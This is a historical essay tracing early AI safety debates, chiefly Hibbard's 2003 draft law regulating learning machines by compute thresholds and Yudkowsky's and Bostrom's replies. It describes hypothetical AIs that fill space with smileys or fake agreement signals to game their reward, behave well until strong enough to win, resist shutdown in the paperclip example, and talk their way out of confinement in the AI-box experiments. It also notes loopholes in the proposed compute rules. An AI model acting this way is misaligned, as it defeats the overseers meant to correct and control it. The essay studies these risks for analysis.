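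Hibbard rejected fixed rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics, because someone has to judge what a rule means in each case, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed using *reinforcement learning* instead, in which a machine tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. Designers choose what counts as a reward, and Hibbard wanted it to be human happiness.

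Engineers would train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser permanently into a much more intelligent machine, which would learn to do whatever made people happy. That machine would also learn to predict happiness, so that it could serve people's future happiness as well as their present happiness.

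Hibbard saw that a crude version of his proposal could be deadly. Suppose a machine scores happiness from 0 to 10, and two people score 8 and 2, an average of 5. If the unhappy person dies, the average among the living rises to 8. He therefore warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. He wanted machines to value people as a mother values her children, caring about each one and attending most to the one in need. In a later message, he suggested counting dead people as maximally unhappy. The unhappy person's death would then lower the average from 5 to 4, so the machine would have a reason to keep that person alive.

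Hibbard was just as wary of giving superintelligence to people. The highest human IQ on record was about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. People who moved their minds into machines could therefore have everyone else at their mercy. He hoped society would allow this only if they accepted a built-in love of all humans.

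Hibbard shared Joy's own doubts about a ban because he thought voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. But he expected them to approve of a rule that machines must love people, just as they approved of safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

### Selfish owners or careless builders

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted his critique of SIAI's guidelines to SL4 and another AI mailing list. He expected individual researchers, many of them well-intentioned, to make the breakthroughs, but wealthy organisations could read the results in journals, hire the researchers or buy their work. A government could also seize the research and forbid publication, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Companies would build AI to make profits, and governments would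 build it to gain political or military power.

He also complained that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so an owner could define them to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines. He argued that only a strong public movement could force organisations like these, through regulation and an agency that monitored AI development, to protect everyone's interests.

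Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He thought a team that knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values could give it a fair set as easily as a selfish one, while a team without that knowledge would get an AI that ignored what its makers thought they had told it. He concluded that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

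The second half of this argument is strong, since an owner who cannot make the machine obey gains nothing from being greedy. The first half has a gap, because a team that can choose fair values may still choose selfish ones. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who truly understood the subject would use it for something so "small and mean", but Hibbard expected the owners to decide, not the people with that understanding.

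Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. They included that AI would improve gradually, with no single project racing ahead, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He said he could not write guidelines that would protect a researcher who did not understand the problem well enough to write them without help. He saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on someone who opposed it. He was willing to treat programs that could not rapidly improve themselves as a matter for ordinary politics, but they were not the kind of AI he worried about.

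On 11 May Hibbard answered the point about officials by comparing AI to nuclear power. Americans expected government workers to check the safety of reactors, and had decided through democratic politics to stop building new ones. He denied that regulating AI would be simple or would guarantee safety, but claimed that unsafe AI was certain without it.

The comparison with nuclear regulation supports Hibbard in one respect. A company that wants to build a reactor has to convince a regulator that the reactor is safe, and the regulator does not need to know how to invent one. But nuclear inspectors know what a dangerous failure looks like and can calculate many of its causes. In 2003 nobody, including the people who hoped to build superintelligent machines, had comparable knowledge of them.

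The two men also disagreed about which part of a machine to make safe. SIAI wanted the AI to reason about its own goals and correct them. Hibbard thought designers should concentrate on its starting values, because the machine would build on them as it learned. A baby begins with simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles, and develops from them a rich attachment to its mother. He expected a machine that began by valuing simple signs of happiness to develop in the same way. He also wanted the people who taught young AIs to pass the same kind of screening as those who control major weapons.

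### Three policies for AI

The discussion split into many threads, which Hibbard drew together on 26 May. He was responding partly to Ben Goertzel, who had pointed out that regulation and careful review could help if AI developed gradually, but that SIAI was mostly worried about a hard takeoff.

Hibbard thought real machine intelligence was decades away because current programs did not connect words to experience. A machine could not reason intelligently about horses, for instance, unless it linked the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of a horse. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, since even a superintelligence would have to learn good judgement from experience. That delay would give the public time to notice and react.

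He then considered three policies: prohibiting AI, as Joy wanted; leaving it alone, as SIAI and most SL4 members wanted; or allowing it under regulation. He thought a ban was politically unlikely and technically impossible, since only a worldwide halt to technological progress could prevent outlaw projects. He thought leaving AI alone would almost certainly be unsafe, and also politically impossible, because people who had grown up with science fiction about dangerous machines would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives.

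But outlaw projects are also a problem for regulation. Hibbard replied that they would have to hide their computers, network connections and staff, which would slow them down. Law-abiding projects could draw on enormous resources. The United States had an annual output of about $10 trillion and a federal budget of $2.3 trillion, and he could imagine the government funding a safe AI project on that scale once voters became frightened.

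Hibbard's plan for regulation has an advantage over a ban that he could have stated more clearly. Under a ban, the authorities have to catch every illegal project indefinitely. Under his plan, they only have to delay illegal projects until a legal one has built a safe superintelligence, which would then deal with them. But this advantage exists only if the legal project is safe. If it isn't, the government will have funded the project that causes the disaster.

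Hibbard called the possibility that other countries might refuse to regulate AI "a disturbing problem", and hoped that democracies, being richer, would develop AI first. Some SL4 members also feared that an outlaw might use AI to make grey goo. He answered that without regulation the chance of unsafe AI was close to 100 per cent, which he thought outweighed any extra risk of such an attack that regulation might cause. He gave no calculation for either risk.

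Yudkowsky responded the same day with a challenge to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed this challenge.

### The draft law of 29 May

Three days later, Hibbard named one. He admitted he had no practical experience in politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and expected professionals to improve on his ideas.

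Hibbard's rule covered any machine that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning its responses to inputs changed over time. Such a machine's only initial reinforcement value had to be human happiness, so nothing else would count as a reward when it began to learn. Human behaviour experts would use examples to train a program to measure happiness from people's expressions, voices and body language.

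Hibbard guessed that N, the threshold in operations per second, might be about 10^15. He wanted a number high enough to leave ordinary computing alone and low enough to exclude machines much more intelligent than people. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they do not learn. Developers of harmless learning programs that needed to exceed the threshold could apply for individual exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the machines. Courts would settle disputes with help from expert witnesses.

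Hibbard described a strict and a less strict way to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project could develop non-exempt learning machines at or above N. The project would resemble the Manhattan Project, with contractors, several competing designs and enough money to attract talented people who might otherwise join an outlaw group. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.

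The less strict version would also license private projects. Government inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were obeying the rule.

To find illegal projects, Hibbard looked for things that are hard to hide:

- Few factories can make advanced chips, so the government could require them to build monitoring into every chip above a certain speed. A chip that detected it was part of a large group working closely on one problem would shut down unless the group had an inspection certificate. Hibbard borrowed the idea from an industry plan to put copyright protection in chips, which he opposed.
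- The government could prohibit open sales of the fastest chips and allow only certified, inspected computing centres to have them.
- Police could recruit informers. An ambitious AI project needs many experts, and Hibbard expected some of them to take bribes or quarrel and turn one another in.
- Treaties could prohibit the military use of learning machines above N. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate regulation and inspection.

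He considered public consent as important as enforcement. He thought that if an AI grew quickly without immediately overthrowing governments, frightened governments might go to war over it, and that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe singularity should let people vote on it.

### The speed limit in numbers

Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to appear in installations like one in Japan, and he linked to a picture of it. That machine performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, 1/25 of N, so his limit would not have affected even a machine of that size in 2003.

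N also falls within the range of estimates of the brain's computing power used at the time. It is ten times Moravec's figure, if one instruction counts as one operation, and one twentieth of Kurzweil's. Hibbard knew such comparisons might fail. Among the surprises that could upset his plan, he listed an AI project reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. That is one ten-thousandth of N, so the law would not have covered it.

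He defined the limit on individual chips as N divided by M, the number of chips it would take to reach N. With M at 1,000, this gives

10^15 ÷ 1,000 = 10^12 operations per second.

Anyone could buy slower chips and connect fewer than 1,000 of them. Hibbard thought 10^12 was about as fast as existing chip technology would ever get, and plenty for the pictures and sound people needed on their own computers.

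Raising M makes the law harder to evade but requires the government to restrict many more ordinary products. With M at 1,000, an outlaw could reach N with 1,000 unrestricted chips, each running at exactly 10^12 operations per second. With M at 10,000, the limit falls to 10^11 and the outlaw needs ten times as many chips, which are harder to hide. Hibbard recognised that outlaws could combine unrestricted chips. In another of his surprises, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 game consoles and hires AI designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

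Nvidia's specifications for the H100, a chip for AI data centres introduced in 2022, give a speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A single H100 is therefore roughly equal to N and a thousand times faster than the limit of 10^12 for open sale. Graphics cards for gaming computers also exceed that limit. These comparisons depend on the type of arithmetic, which Hibbard did not specify. The H100 is more than ten times slower at the 64-bit precision often used in scientific simulations.

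A government that had kept N at 10^15 would now have to inspect or exempt much ordinary machine learning. It could raise N, but Hibbard chose the number to keep machines from greatly exceeding human intelligence, not to reflect the size of the largest computers. Faster chips are no reason to think that a machine would need more computing power than before to greatly exceed human intelligence.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a numerical threshold that looks similar but measures something else. It counts all the operations used to train a model, however long the training takes. A developer whose general-purpose model needed more than 10^25 operations normally has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the most serious risks. A machine running at N would reach that total after

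10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years.

Hibbard's law would apply to this machine from the first day, even though the machine would not reach the European threshold in its builder's lifetime. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each running at N, would pass that threshold in about 12 days.

A limit on speed is easier to check in advance, because an inspector can count the chips before anyone runs a program. But it doesn't limit how long a machine runs, so a team could run one at half of N for twice as long, do the same amount of training and stay within the law. Hibbard's definition of learning leaves another gap. Developers could train a program on a licensed machine and then freeze it, so that its responses no longer changed. The law would arguably not have covered the finished program, however capable it was.

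### What the enforcement plan answered

Hibbard's message proposed a way to find and inspect powerful machines and a rule about what those machines should value. A government could adopt either without the other. It could use the same monitored chips, licences and inspectors to enforce a different safety rule or a temporary halt, and a laboratory could build a machine that valued happiness even if no law required it.

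The enforcement plan supplies much of the detail Yudkowsky demanded. An official can count chips, look up their speed and ask for a certificate without a theory of intelligence. The plan would also restrict access to the largest computers, which addresses Yudkowsky's fear that enough computing power would let people create AI without understanding it.

The proposal only partly meets Yudkowsky's objection that officials cannot judge a design. Officials could easily check whether a machine was slower than the speed limit, N. Above that speed, they would have to decide whether an exempt program would stay harmless, or whether a licensed design really valued only happiness. Making the designers prove their case helps if an inspector can recognise a bad argument. But an inspector could confirm that a machine's rewards came from a happiness recogniser without knowing how the recogniser would respond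 to unfamiliar inputs.

The plan would also fail if Yudkowsky was right about a hard takeoff. Hibbard thought regulation would be counterproductive at that stage of research, and he did not expect serious political support for it until machines showed real intelligence. Replacing the world's chips with monitored ones would then take years, so a takeoff that lasted days would be over long before the replacement was finished.

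Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that would make a safe singularity more likely. Whether Hibbard's rule did depended on the value it required. If that value was a mistake, strict enforcement would make matters worse, because every lawful project would have to build it in.

### Smiles and happiness

Yudkowsky attacked the required value within two hours of receiving the draft. He wrote, in a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day, that the machine could satisfy the rule with "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people or expected to lose a fight with them. Inspectors inside the design team could therefore watch it behave well for years without learning anything about this danger.

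Yudkowsky also thought the draft showed why Congress should stay out of regulating AI. He wrote that democracy gave lawmakers an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He added that if he did want to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement design as "invariably fatal", but he did not explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

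Hibbard answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe only by preventing it from being intelligent. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that people are happy when they have friends, freedom, food and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs, rather than just grab the quickest reward. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

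The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom was editing. In the chapter, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether the proposed AI would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". On 5 June Hibbard objected that any superintelligence would recognise people better than people do, and that such pictures could not fool it. In a sharper public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

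Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them into the categories someone else intended. He used a well-known story about an army program that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Its examples fitted either distinction, and it had learned the wrong one. Yudkowsky argued that a program the size of a galaxy could make the same mistake.

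On 12 June Yudkowsky gave an example in which trainers show an AI three human smiles, labelled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled bad. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen labels. Later, the AI sees eighteen new pictures, including two human smiles and three smileys. The first rule counts two of them as good, while the second counts five. The new pictures don't show which rule the trainers had in mind.

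While the AI is young, it cannot make trillions of smileys, so the difference never shows up and nobody corrects it. Once it is superintelligent, it can tell that its trainers are horrified. But if it is following the second rule, it will give their frowns little weight compared with a galaxy full of tiny smiles.

This removes the contradiction that Hibbard complained about. A machine can understand the difference between a person and a smiley and still count both as rewards, just as Bostrom's park bench builder could understand morality and go on making benches. Yudkowsky's example shows that trainers cannot be sure which rule a machine has learned. But they might teach it the right one with better training examples, so the example does not prove his 2003 claim that reinforcement learning must end this way. Hibbard had reason to ask for a general proof, which Yudkowsky did not give.

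By then Hibbard had changed his design, proposing in a 2004 paper that the machine should keep learning what counts as a human and as happiness, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. On 7 June 2006 he rejected his fixed recogniser of 2001, though he still wanted long-term human happiness to be the basic reward. Yudkowsky replied that the new version moved the same problem to the signal of agreement, since a machine rewarded for agreement could fill space with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!". Three days later Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He still assumed that the machine would treat the reward as a sign of what people meant rather than as something to manufacture.

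Even a machine that recognised people correctly might make them happy in ways they would hate. Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, suggested that it could find the pleasure centres in their brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that he meant long-term satisfaction with life, including love, meaningful work and conversation, and that nobody would mistake permanent stimulation for that. Powell replied that he cared about what people said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would be built only to make them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. This brings people's wishes into the definition but does not settle what the machine should do when someone knowingly chooses a less happy life.

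If Congress had enacted Hibbard's 2003 draft immediately, within about a year the law would have required a design that he wanted to replace. SIAI's theory became outdated just as quickly. In June 2006 Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except possibly a piece of standard mathematics. A rule about access to large computers would have outlasted both theories, although its numbers would have needed revision.

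### Who would enforce a safe design

*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a broad movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. Hibbard argued that societies had moved towards equality while people were roughly equal in intelligence, and that superintelligent machines could end both that trend and the rough equality in intelligence.

Hibbard took SIAI's advice to stay out of politics to mean that SIAI would have to build AI before anyone else. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought SIAI was very unlikely to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten SIAI's members with prison if they continued. His example was George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device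 in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was similarly threatened.

In May 2006, Hibbard sent the organisers of a conference on the singularity a message titled *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who except a government would make other developers use its design. James Hughes of Trinity College in Connecticut wrote on one of the mailing lists that had discussed the conference that he agreed regulation had received too little attention.

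The question exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's position. He said a single careless project could destroy the world, so a safe design would protect people only if every project used it, or if the first superintelligence was safe and could stop the others. He had ruled out enforcement and was relying on the right people to build the first superintelligence.

The two sides later moved closer but still disagreed. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard told Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's director, that he worried more about machines serving a rich and powerful few than about machines failing to learn human values. He argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied, much as Bostrom had to Yudkowsky in 1998, that ability does not imply motivation. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof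 of a technical solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

Hibbard and Muehlhauser also discussed slowing AI down. Hibbard thought it was impossible, because companies, armies, investors and medical researchers all wanted more capable machines. Muehlhauser thought it was very difficult but suggested persuading a few leading researchers to change course, or getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. He admitted that the second idea might start an arms race.

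In September 2012 Hibbard wrote "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column" (listed in Hibbard, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*). That December he won SIAI's prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference and became a research associate of the institute. From 2015 he campaigned for developers to be more open about their AI systems, and in 2016 he published a petition for transparent AI.

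## The turn to existential risk, 2001 to 2009

Few of the people most worried about superintelligence supported Hibbard when he proposed an AI law in 2003. Some had already turned from asking whether to forbid the technology to asking how likely a disaster was, how it would happen and what would make it less likely. Nick Bostrom did the most to set out these questions, beginning with a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001.

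Bostrom announced a written version in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. It instead became a journal article, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), published the following March, when he was at Yale University. He thanked Joy for discussions and noted that the controversy over the *Wired* essay had drawn attention to some of these dangers. He complained that scholars had studied "the life-habits of the dung fly" more than threats to humanity's survival.

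### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom classified risks by *scope*, meaning how many people they affect, and *intensity*, meaning how badly each person suffers. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good. He gave examples for five boxes of a grid and reserved the sixth for his subject:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
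| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An *existential risk*, in his definition, is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

In Bostrom's classification, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. He counted a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that endurable did not mean acceptable. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods objected in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), that he had set the threshold unnecessarily high and demoted history's worst violence to a lesser category. The classification has practical consequences because Bostrom wanted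 the reduction of existential risk to be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole, and work against endurable disasters would have to compete with that priority.

He argued for a separate category because people manage most dangers by trial and error. They suffer an accident, study it and change the rules, which nobody can do after extinction.

Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. He counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because the people who carried it out could not be certain that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, even though it could not have done so. By the same reasoning, people could not dismiss the danger from superintelligence just because no one had proved that such a machine was possible.

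Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and did not give a deadline or break the figure down by cause, so readers could not tell how much of the risk he attributed to AI. He also said that a chance of 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention. His case for studying the risks therefore holds even if 25 per cent is far too high, but justifying any particular remedy would also require some idea of how much it would change the risk.

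### Badly programmed superintelligence

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, people survive but can never develop beyond the human condition. In a *shriek*, they or their successors move beyond that condition but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things that made it valuable.

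He ranked the possible bangs roughly by likelihood, though he meant the order mainly as a starting point for discussion. The first six were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people unknowingly live
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology, such as grey goo

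Joy's most detailed case was engineered disease, which Bostrom ranked just below a programming error in a superintelligence. In his example of such an error, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. Its makers have mistakenly made this task its ultimate goal, when it should have been a step towards something people wanted. Since more computing power helps, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question.

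Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the shrieks. A machine with faulty goals might take over without killing everyone, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and shape the future according to its own values. Teaching designers how to make a machine obey them would help with the first danger but make the second easier to bring about. Bostrom gave little weight to a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human intelligence, a scenario he associated with Warwick and the mass media.

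### Timing instead of prohibition

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world had many independent powers and limited surveillance. For some technologies an imperfect ban is good enough. If nearly all manufacturers stop making a chemical that destroys ozone, they prevent nearly all the damage. But a single machine that copies itself in the wild might destroy the living world. Suppose that 100 laboratories could build one, and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a ban. The chance that they all obey is

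0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so the ban would probably fail.

His alternative was *differential technological development*, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers could attack. Yudkowsky had recommended much the same approach in 2001 under the name "selective support".

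Such a policy can do some good without universal cooperation, since a vaccine that arrives a year early protects people for that year whatever other countries do. It is harder to apply to research that helps attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom considered such research neutral unless it took place in "countries we identify as responsible", which it would strengthen against potential enemies. He did not explain how to identify those countries, and their rivals would presumably have chosen different ones.

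The hardest case was superintelligence, which he listed as both a danger and a technology worth promoting. He favoured getting it early, arguing that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world had dangerous nanomachines but no defence against them.

Bostrom's definition would also make a permanent halt to technological progress an existential disaster if it came before people could develop beyond the human condition. He would call this a "crunch", even if everyone felt safe. A moratorium would count only if it became permanent. A permanent halt would be a disaster only if humanity's potential lies in becoming more than human, as transhumanists believe. Langdon Winner, who told Congress in 2003 that he hoped nobody would ever build a superior intelligence, would have had no reason to accept the definition.

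Bostrom did not rule out coercion. He imagined that a laboratory had just developed a machine that could build almost anything atom by atom. Other laboratories were about to catch up, and destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences against them. He wanted countries to limit the use of such machines and monitor them closely until defences were ready. If a country refused, others would try persuasion, then threats and finally a pre-emptive attack, even if it had started no violence. Joy had proposed inspections but nothing this severe. Bostrom's example was about nanotechnology, and he did not extend it to AI.

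### The paperclip example

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned against imagining a superintelligence as a very clever person. It might have no humanlike motives at all. In 1998 he had used park benches to make this point, and now he described a machine whose only ultimate goal was to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. His account takes a few sentences, but it is possible to fill in the steps:

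1. **A well-meaning team makes a mistake.** The programmers want something useful but design the goal system badly, so the machine values only paperclips.
2. **The machine becomes far more intelligent and keeps its goal.** Bostrom thought the rise from human level to superintelligence might take days. The machine may come to understand exactly what its makers wanted, but if it adopted their goal it would make fewer paperclips, so it doesn't.
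3. **It acquires material.** An adult human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four small paperclips. The machine gives some value to the paperclips and none to the person.
4. **It prevents interference.** People who noticed the plan would try to switch the machine off, which would cost it far more paperclips than their iron could supply. This is a much stronger reason to disable or kill them.
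5. **It expands.** It turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

The machine buys wire and resists being switched off because both help it achieve its goal. It needs no anger, fear or love of power to do any of this.

Limiting the number of paperclips does not clearly solve the problem. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If each independent count has a one in a thousand chance of error, two matching counts reduce the doubt to about one in a million, and three to about one in a billion. A machine trying to be as certain as possible might turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

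All these stories assume that the machine pursues a definite goal as hard as it can. Burden and colleagues point out that humans do not obviously behave this way, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. The most important step is that the machine would protect its goal, and Bostrom claimed this only for machines with a clearly identified top goal. The example therefore shows that a superintelligence could destroy people without malice, but not whether researchers would build such a machine.

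Bostrom also drew hope from the same step, arguing that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not choose to become unfriendly, just as someone who truly cares about a friend does not want to become a person who would hurt that friend. He therefore recommended making friendliness a superintelligence's explicit top goal. But such a machine would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly, which is why Yudkowsky had wanted an AI to treat its stated goal as uncertain.

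People had often suggested confining a superintelligence to an isolated computer. Bostrom doubted that this would work, and cited some preliminary experimental evidence. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists two such experiments in 2002, in March and July. In each, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded a volunteer gatekeeper to release it. The results are poor evidence about how trained guards would behave, since there were only two volunteers and nothing was at stake, but a superintelligence might also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

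After describing these dangers, Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His argument depended on which technology came first. Let n be the risk of extinction from nanotechnology and s the risk from superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence comes first, it can deal with nanotechnology, and the total risk is roughly s. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is

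n + (1 − n) × s.

If n and s are both 20 per cent, this gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 36 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if superintelligence comes first.

But the comparison assumes that s is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. Suppose a delay gives researchers time to reduce s from 20 to 5 per cent, and that nanotechnology poses a risk of only 10 per cent in the meantime. The total is then

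0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145,

or 14.5 per cent, which makes waiting safer than hurrying. Bostrom gave no figures for either risk or for how quickly care would reduce the danger from superintelligence. Without them, "with great care" and "as soon as possible" may be conflicting advice. He had recognised this in 1998, when he told Yudkowsky that a year's delay would be right if it greatly improved people's chances of survival.

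### When SIAI changed its purpose

SIAI set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but by the end of the decade it was mainly trying to prevent a bad one. Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when this change happened, and the surviving documents suggest that it took several years.

SIAI's stated purpose on its US tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It used this wording from 2000 to 2006 and changed it in 2007, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Yudkowsky's views may have changed before the wording did. In *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, he already thought that programmers had to design an AI to be friendly, but he still wanted SIAI to build one early. By May 2003 he was warning Hibbard that the real danger was people destroying the world by accident.

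In May 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which he called his earlier faith in a naturally benevolent superintelligence a mistake. He proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. The plan still involved building such a machine, but it no longer gave a reason to start immediately. It left basic questions open, including how much agreement the machine would need before it acted.

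SIAI also stopped acting like an organisation that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky and several colleagues worked on the mathematics of self-improving machines but published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AI research without comparable progress on safety.

Yudkowsky told the story himself in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled that in 2001 he had kept finding new justifications for the plan he already had, and had conceded errors gradually without saying outright that he had been wrong. He recognised his mistake when he understood the idea of an *optimisation process*, meaning anything, such as natural selection, that steers the world towards particular outcomes, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote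 that in late 2002 he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and saw how dangerous they were.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six years after the event, using his own past to teach readers about error, and he admitted that his memory had faded. One reader quoted a message he wrote on 9 December 2002 and asked whether it came before or after the change, since the text left this unclear. But Yudkowsky's warnings to Hibbard five months later fit the date he gave. He probably changed his mind in late 2002, while SIAI did not revise its stated purpose until 2007.

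Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, took a less favorable view of this history. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) presented evidence that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. Yudkowsky's reversal shows that he could abandon a view he had held publicly for years, but it also gives readers a reason to discount his confidence in the views that replaced it. The arguments for those views still have to be judged on their merits.

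### Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk

In 2008 Yudkowsky published "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", the chapter that Hibbard had criticised in draft. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky argued that the greatest danger of AI was that people would decide too early that they understood it. He thought they would expect a machine to have human motives because human minds were the only ones they knew.

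He distinguished two ways well-meaning programmers could fail. In a *philosophical failure*, they build the machine they intended, but its intended purpose turns out to be bad for people. In a *technical failure*, the machine does not do what they expected, like the program that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks. Either failure could produce a machine that had another use for human beings, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" (quoted in Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*).

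To explain why the danger might arrive suddenly, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer. While each splitting atom caused on average fewer than one other atom to split, any reaction died away. With the last layer, the average rose to 1.0006. At that rate the reaction doubles after about 1,155 generations, because

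1.0006^1,155 ≈ 2,

and it goes on doubling until somebody stops it. At 0.9994 it would have halved over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky thought AI might cross a similar threshold, once each improvement a program made to itself led on average to more than one further improvement of the same size. Steady, unremarkable progress before that point would then give no assurance of steady progress after it. Nobody had measured such a number for an AI program, though, and physicists could measure Fermi's reaction as they built the pile.

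He then sorted the possible responses to a global danger by how many people would have to cooperate:

- **Everyone.** A single person or small group can defeat the plan by refusing. Yudkowsky considered such plans unworkable, and a worldwide ban on AI would be one of them.
- **A majority.** Most voters, legislators or countries have to agree, but a few can refuse without ruining the plan. This sometimes works, but it takes decades and enormous effort.
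- **A few.** A small group with enough talent, determination and money completes a particular task. He called this a local strategy and thought it was usually the most practical.

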